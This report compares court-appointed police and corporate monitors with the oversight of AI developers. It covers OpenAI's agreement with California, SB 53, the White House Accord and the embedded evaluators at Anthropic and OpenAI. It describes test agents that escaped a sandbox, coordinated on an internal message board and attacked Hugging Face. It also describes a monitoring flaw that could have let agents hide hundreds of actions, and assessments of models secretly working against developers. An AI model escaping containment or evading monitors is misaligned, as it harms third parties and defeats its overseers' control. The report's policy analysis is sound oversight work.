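Police reforms have lasted longer in some cities than in others, and the same city can look like a success or a failure depending on when it is evaluated. In Pittsburgh, an evaluation published in 2005 found that the reforms "remained in full force", but a later one found that they had eroded under a new mayor who disliked the decree. Cincinnati showed little or no backsliding on the use of force six years after its agreement ended, but by 2018 city leaders and the police chief had abandoned their commitment to it.

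Eight years after federal oversight ended, an outside review of Washington's police found that the department's policy on force was still good and that excessive force hadn't returned as a problem. But the department's investigations had become worse, and in 2008, the year the oversight ended, it had weakened its rule that officers report every use of force. Less complete reporting makes it harder to be sure that force stayed low.

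The effect on companies may fade because of what their managers think the monitor is for. Gallo and colleagues used machine learning to measure how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on investor calls. The executives' language improved while the monitor was there and then slipped back, much as their companies' record on violations did. The measure is indirect, since executives may only have been saying what they thought the government wanted to hear. Improvements lasted longer when monitors had done similar work before or stayed longer, which suggests that appointing an inexperienced monitor for a short term is a poor way to save money.

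Root Martinez, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the choice of monitor matters too. Prosecutors tend to favour lawyers, even when the failure was in engineering or finance. Volkswagen's monitor had a broader task than most, covering leadership and internal reporting as well as compliance with the rules.

Changes in who works for an organisation may last longer than changes in how closely it is monitored. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians* (Cox, Cunningham and Ortega, 2021) found that, in cities sued over discriminatory police hiring, the threat of a lawsuit reduced killings of non-white civilians in the long run, and departments were still more diverse 25 years later. These suits weren't a form of monitoring, and they changed more than hiring, so the comparison is only suggestive. Under its decree, Los Angeles created a permanent unit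 to audit its own police, which one legal scholar called the most important change the decree made.

### Information, compliance and outcomes

There is strong evidence that monitoring improves information, provided that monitors don't rely on the organisation's own account the way Facebook's early privacy assessors did. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is the best evidence because it assigned factories at random. Police monitors have also told judges things that a department would have concealed. Cincinnati's police chief and some of his commanders withheld data from the monitoring team and ordered one member out of police headquarters. In 2005 the monitor reported this to the court, and the judge made the city's agreement enforceable by court order.

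There is moderate evidence that monitoring raises recorded compliance. Chicago's grades have risen from one report to the next, and other cities have met enough of their requirements to leave their decrees. But no study compares them with similar departments that tried to adopt the same policies without a monitor. People also get better at documenting whatever an outsider checks. Campbell found that Seattle officers' arrest reports became 42 words (26 percent) longer after the investigation. Longer reports may help supervisors spot unlawful arrests, or may just protect the officers who wrote them.

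The claim that monitoring improves outcomes has the weakest support. The evidence that companies commit fewer violations while a monitor is in place is reasonably convincing. Goh's results also suggest improvement among police, but they cover few departments. For both companies and police, the evidence that improvements last after the monitor leaves is poor. Nobody has assigned monitors at random to police departments or large companies. With only 20 police decrees in the programme's first 23 years, even an experiment would take decades to produce clear results.

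## Dated commitments by AI developers and what enforces them

AI developers have made the public many safety promises, some with dates, and can usually change them whenever they like. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave up some of that freedom on 27 October 2025, when it signed an agreement with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business when OpenAI sought to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. California's attorney general could have objected because he supervises charities that hold assets in the state. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he agreed not to object, relying on a list of promises about how OpenAI would run itself afterwards. Delaware's attorney general obtained a very similar list.

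### What OpenAI promised California

Most of the promises are meant to keep the nonprofit in charge of the company. These have dates or notice periods:

| Promise | Timing | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Within a year of the restructuring | The lists of directors |
| The company publishes a report on progress toward its mission | At least once a year | Whether a report has appeared, and what is in it |
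| Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office | Every quarter | Nothing, unless one side discloses it |
| Members of a nonprofit board committee are available to meet the office | Twice a year | Nothing, unless one side discloses it |
| The nonprofit gives written notice before agreeing to certain major changes | At least 21 days ahead | Whether a change happened, but not when the notice arrived |

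The second director matters because almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board, so the nonprofit's directors are largely supervising themselves. When OpenAI signed, the exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can order safety measures, including blocking a model release that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow. This power is close to a hold point, but a hold point needs an outside check, and the committee is part of OpenAI.

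The 21-day notice rule covers a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights as a shareholder, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use them up with a vague letter. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the change and charge the nonprofit for their work. But the agreement gives him no express power to veto the change, so the notice mainly gives him time to go to court.

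The right to charge for experts applies only to changes that need notice. OpenAI doesn't need to give notice of how it tests a dangerous model, so Bonta can't use this right to send an engineer to examine the testing.

The agreement has a partial schedule and some reporting, but no monitor, no stipulated penalties and no rule for extending a deadline. If OpenAI missed a date, the attorney general could negotiate or take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority both sides accepted. He couldn't ask for a contempt finding straight away, because no judge has ordered OpenAI to keep these promises. In this respect the agreement resembles the out-of-court settlements the Justice Department makes with some police forces.

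The lack of an extension rule could also hurt OpenAI. Suppose its chosen director had fallen ill a week before the deadline. In Baltimore, the parties and the monitor could have agreed on a new date and told the judge. OpenAI would have needed a new written agreement, or would have had to rely on Bonta to overlook the breach. The public might not have found out about either.

The agreement also has no end date. It lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, so OpenAI can't win release by complying for several years, as a police department can.

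### The first year

Not For Private Gain, a group that criticised the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Five people from two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review. They relied on public information and gave each of 20 promises a status. The table shows how many promises received each status (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

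| Status | Promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The headquarters are still in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general's office |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources |
| Uncertain | 1 | Setting up three committees of independent directors |
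| To be determined | 2 | The second director and the public report |

The critics could confirm that OpenAI had kept its promise in only a quarter of cases. For eight other promises, they found no sign of a breach and assumed OpenAI had kept them. That was fair to OpenAI, but it also shows how little outsiders can learn without a monitor. A police monitor in Chicago would not give the city credit for commitments like those eight, because the city has to supply proof that it complied.

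Some of the doubtful grades concern promises that would be hard to check even with full access. OpenAI's company directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with this promise because of its security failures in 2026. But directors who consider only the mission can still make bad decisions, so a monitor would need to see what they read and discussed beforehand.

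Under the agreement, the company must also have a majority of independent directors, and its own board decides who counts as independent. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director who works for the company. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are large customers of OpenAI. Whether that compromises their independence is a matter of opinion.

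#### The second director

Soon after the review, on 9 September 2026, OpenAI met its commitment to a second director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), in which a group of critics graded the agreement's first year, accepted that this satisfied the promise but called it a last-minute effort to do the bare minimum, although OpenAI still had about seven weeks left. The critics' stronger point is that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

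The requirement that "at least one current" director of the nonprofit serve only there leaves some room for argument. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, an existing director had to give up a seat at the company. If it meant anyone on the nonprofit's board a year later, a newcomer like Christiano would satisfy the requirement. The critics read it the second way, and under either reading there is one more director without a seat at the company. A monitor would normally settle a question like this at the start, before either side knows which reading will favor it.

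#### The public report

OpenAI had published no report on its mission when Not For Private Gain wrote, and it isn't clear from public coverage whether one has appeared since. The group thought the first report was due soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October 2026. OpenAI could answer that "at least annually" doesn't set a date for the first report. Hampton Roads' sewer decree had a similar gap until the parties added a final date.

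The agreement also requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so a brochure about charitable grants might satisfy it. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how often the safety committee has used its powers, what OpenAI told the committee about security incidents, and how much money and how many staff the committee has. Those questions have definite answers that readers could compare from year to year.

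#### Resources for the safety committee

The committee appears to use its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data had caused other delays and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own.

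The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as a failure to resource the committee properly, which it says the agreement requires. The agreement requires the company only to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board decide what is reasonable if the two disagree. Nine directors sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's board is unlikely to dispute what the company provides. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

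In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the agreement because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta took OpenAI to court six months later, but over a different issue.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack computers. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, inside a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. About 700 of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to use. Not For Private Gain pieced together what happened from OpenAI's own disclosures and news reports:

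| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start communicating on an improvised message board inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the test but advise that it need not stop |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests after patching the server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |

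OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The warning signs appeared over two months, during a period when senior staff were supposed to be available to Bonta's office at least quarterly. The public doesn't know whether they met, or whether anyone mentioned the problem. OpenAI may not have understood the problem's significance in time to mention it.

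Bonta's office opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims that OpenAI's misleading statements and unsafe conduct violated California's Unfair Competition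 Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a community or a large number of people.

No court has ruled on any of this. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's reports to the state and isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out. Some of the cases may have been minor. Bonta's office says it can't tell how serious the problem is, because OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

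OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, which supports Pusateri's point about the industry but doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

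The dispute over documents shows a gap in the 2025 agreement, which gave nobody a standing right to inspect OpenAI's testing records. So Bonta had to ask for them after the damage was done, from a company that was preparing to defend itself. A monitor with access could have told him whether there were 80 serious incidents or a handful.

#### What the state wants

The state wants orders that would stop the alleged violations and make OpenAI test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

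The total would depend on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That amount would be trivial for OpenAI, where the nonprofit's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion. If the court instead counted each customer misled by a false statement, a million customers would bring the figure to $5 billion. A stipulated penalty would have avoided this uncertainty by setting in advance both the amount per violation and what counts as one violation.

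Reuters, the Associated Press and International Business Times UK mention no request for an outside monitor in their accounts of the suit. A judge could probably still appoint one if the state won, since the Unfair Competition Law allows whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including the appointment of a receiver. The two sides could also agree on a monitor in a settlement, which is how most of the police monitors got their jobs. OpenAI has voluntarily started to let outsiders in, and announced its first embedded evaluators on the day of the lawsuit (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

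Neither of the state's two claims is for breach of the 2025 agreement, which contains very little about how OpenAI should test models. The agreement's dated promises concern directors, reports and meetings, so OpenAI could have kept them all and still let its agents attack Hugging Face.

### Promises a company can rewrite

OpenAI's more specific promises about dangerous models are in its Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. OpenAI wrote the framework, judges whether it has complied, and can change it. The framework has at least one dated commitment, to review the document at least once a year and update it if necessary. By September 2026, that version was 17 months old. OpenAI may have kept its promise by reviewing the framework and deciding that nothing needed changing, but outsiders can't tell.

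In the framework, OpenAI also said it would update the document before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, because it had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need. It then rated a new model, Astra, critical for hacking without having made the update. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have had them ready. OpenAI did slow its training after the Hugging Face attack, and in August it promised to revise the framework. But it was supposed to plan the safeguards first, and there was no outside check to hold the model back until it had.

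A company can also make a real sacrifice to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company complained that it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave competition much more weight in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead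 over a competitor.

The argument for this change is that one careful company may achieve little by stopping if others carry on, and might hand the lead to someone less careful. The argument against it is that Anthropic will feel the most pressure to cut corners when a competitor is close behind, and the pledge no longer applies in that situation. Cummins had the same worry about rival engine makers, but a judge held them to the same deadline, whereas no one holds Anthropic's competitors to its policy.

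The new policy replaces the pledge with risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for safety work. Dated goals are easier to check than a pledge to pause in circumstances that may never arise. But Anthropic chooses the goals and can move the dates on its own, whereas Hampton Roads would need a court's approval. If Anthropic wants outsiders to trust its roadmap, it could at least keep every earlier version online, so that anyone can see which dates have changed and whether it moved them before or after missing them.

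### When breaking a framework becomes illegal

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these documents enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the reason within 30 days. Developers also may not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

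SB 53 therefore gives the public part of a consent decree's protection without a lawsuit having to come first. The developer still writes most of its own obligations, which gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and lists these differences:

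| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risks | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

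If this comparison is right, OpenAI's promises are stronger in the document it wrote for itself than in the one a court can enforce. That isn't necessarily bad faith. A lawyer would advise any company to promise regulators only what it is sure it can deliver, and a company may stop publishing goals if it is penalized for every one it misses. But the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and its enforceable commitments are weakest for internal testing.

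Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for developers' frameworks. SB 53 already lists subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer decides how strict to be on most of them. In Gujarat, by contrast, the state set the emission limits for factories.

The penalty is also small. A developer that expects to gain more than $1 million by releasing a model early has a financial reason to break its framework and pay, much as National Steel had a reason to delay its furnace controls. That reason is weaker than it looks, because the attorney general might count several violations and bad publicity could cost the developer more than the penalty. But the developer pays the penalty only if the attorney general finds out about the breach, and there is no monitor to report it.

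Bonta's November case makes an Unfair Competition claim rather than one directly under SB 53, and that claim might matter more for voluntary promises. If a court finds that OpenAI misled the public by describing precautions it wasn't taking, developers would have to treat their unofficial frameworks as statements they can be sued over. That would discourage false promises, and perhaps specific ones too, since a vague promise is harder to prove false. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with measures such as independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

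### The White House Accord and the pledges before it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

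In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models before release and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Sixteen companies eventually signed. Nobody monitored compliance, but in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

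A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret and the researchers could count only what was public. Not For Private Gain had the same difficulty, which a monitor with confidential access could have resolved.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The deadline made it easy to count which companies were late, but there was no consequence for being late, and a company could meet the deadline with a weak framework.

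xAI presented a draft safety report in Paris and said it would finish the report within three months. It missed that deadline, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), and published a final version in August. xAI received some bad press for the delay but no penalty.

The 2026 accord improves on these pledges by adding an outside auditor, so companies would no longer be the only ones checking their own work. How much this helps will depend on who picks and pays the auditor and what the auditor may examine. An auditor the company chooses could be as lenient as auditors in Gujarat once were, and one who relies on managers' descriptions of their "internal controls" could miss as much as Facebook's assessor did.

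## Who checks AI developers now

In September 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same. By December both companies had agreements with embedded evaluators, though on very different terms.

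### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and access to its internal systems. NDTV reported that their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

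Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models stay off limits. CNA reported that METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Readers of Facebook's first privacy assessment had no such help from the assessor in judging its blacked-out passages.

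METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve it |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can dispute |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | The evaluator, on similar terms to the second level |

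SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting a new evaluator on a small job makes sense, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, which will read the review before deciding whether to expand SecureBio's role.

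These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

METR had worked under weaker terms in the spring, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the four could block the report as a whole, but each could have dropped out silently before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore couldn't have known whether a company with something to hide had taken part and left. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

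On 20 October, five days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had agreed to under older rules. Anthropic had the right to veto it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, so the right to veto did no visible harm, though it could have made them more cautious as they wrote.

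#### The November reports

On 5 November METR published a much deeper investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI had caused most of the speedup.

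METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The cuts covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out. (The newsletter's author is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI.)

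Anthropic has a good reason to keep this evidence private, since a description of how to do AI research twice as fast would be valuable to a competitor. Lawmakers would also want the evidence before deciding whether to slow Anthropic down, which gives the company another reason to withhold it. METR handled this as well as it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

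The right to redact was also broader than the one Anthropic had described in October. METR wrote that it covered any non-public information in the post. The difference may be due to older terms, since an 11-week investigation that ended in early November would have begun in August. METR's next report should show whether the narrower categories now apply.

Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the acceleration report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic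 acceleration".

Readers would probably not have learned about this disagreement from Anthropic alone, but nobody is required to settle it. When Chicago disputes a grade, a judge receives its objection along with the monitor's report. Anthropic wrote its own threshold and, unless someone shows that the company has broken a law, can also decide whether it has crossed that threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

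OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. Instead of giving one organisation broad access, it signed agreements with four, each with its own question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describe the work:

| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
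| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways that its own tests missed? | Samples of the model from different stages of training, with records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What is going on inside models while OpenAI trains them? | Models' internal workings and training runs |

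(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model is rewarded for success. Alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend.)

Apollo has the most detailed plan. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that the models don't try to do so even under tough testing, that they haven't tried to while working inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest.

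Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a second phase of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. Its work would then be closer to a monitor's, because it could compare OpenAI's findings with OpenAI's actions. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a second project, a review of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

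Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. OpenAI may remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That limit could hide the most important findings, since the July attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models. Goodfire is more like a consultant than a monitor because it is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

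#### What employees can tell Apollo

Apollo can't publish something based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. To publish that, Apollo would have to find the gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

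Employees can be wrong, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. The rules on who may talk to Apollo are harder to defend. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the team has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Someone who wanted to tip off Apollo anonymously, as sources did with New York's jail monitor, would have to expect OpenAI to hear about the approach.

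#### Altman's September promise

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that someone who had no Slack access and could speak only to approved colleagues would hardly count as an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

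Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. All three have a personal reason to criticise OpenAI, but they also saw these arrangements from the inside.

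OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

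The critics are right that most people wouldn't call this employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. But narrow work can still be useful. In four months of concentrated work, Apollo may learn more about whether OpenAI's models hide their intentions than a generalist with Slack access would.

November's terms were also better than those OpenAI had offered in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI escorted them on site, and their computers never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, and a summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive parts, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, according to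 CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The November terms let Apollo disclose redactions independently.

If work on the new programme began on the day of the announcement, Transluce would finish its first assessment at the end of December and Apollo would finish in mid-March 2027.

### Evaluators and court-appointed monitors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't send them home. The table compares the evaluators with Baltimore's police monitor:

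| | Baltimore's monitor | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The judge | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The city | METR's donors | METR's donors, for its part |
| Who sets the scope? | The decree and a yearly plan | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement |
| Who can end the work? | The judge | Either side | Either side |
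| Who publishes? | The monitor, through the court | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Who can compel a remedy? | The judge | Nobody, under the agreement | Nobody, under the agreement |

The contracts may require notice before either side leaves, but no court order keeps the evaluators in place. Microsoft's technical committee, which could also read the company's source code, was backed by a court judgment.

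The evaluators depend less on payment from the companies they check than most monitors do. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so a company can't withhold a fee after a bad report. But the company can refuse to invite METR back, which would be a serious loss for an organisation that needs access to the most advanced models. An auditor in Gujarat who lost a client for being too strict could look for another factory, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI.

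#### Risk and schedules

These evaluators mostly test claims about risk. Neither company has publicly given anyone a monitor's job of checking its promises against their dates.

When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and noted that the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies (METR, 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* similarly describes independent teams using their own methods to assess a particular capability. Mowshowitz objects in his newsletter that none of the four new assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

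Suppose a developer promises to have a system monitoring every internal AI agent by 1 July, but it isn't ready until December. An evaluator who arrives in October might find that the agents can't do much harm and report that the risk is low. A compliance monitor would report that the developer was three months late. If the system had been ready on time but didn't work, the monitor might record the milestone as met, while the evaluator would find the danger. Assessing the risk is usually more important, but the public can't learn from that assessment whether the developer keeps its promises, which is worth knowing before relying on the next one.

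The difference also affects what happens after a bad finding. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. Under a police decree, the monitor would add the repair to the next monitoring plan and check it.

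METR could move closer to that role. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it publish on the company's practices as well as its risks, so it could compare Anthropic's roadmap with what the company has done. METR also favours periodic assessments of whole companies over testing each model at its release, as its *Progress Report* (2026) explains. These would cover models that a company uses but hasn't released. If METR asked the same questions each time, readers could see whether a company was improving, as they can with Chicago's twice-yearly grades.

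### People and money

METR is growing quickly but is still small. It lists 25 technical staff, apart from its leaders, so the six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number. The rest have to assess OpenAI's training run, do research and advise the European AI Office. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Oakland spent about a third of that on 23 years of police oversight. METR therefore probably has less trouble raising money than finding people who understand AI systems and don't already work for a company that builds them.

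METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large numbers of free tokens from the companies, the units in which they sell the use of their models. It also helped to invent the kind of safety framework it now reviews. OpenAI's framework credits METR with first introducing responsible scaling policies, on which many developers based their safety frameworks. Police monitors face the same difficulty when they have to judge the results of a department policy they wrote.

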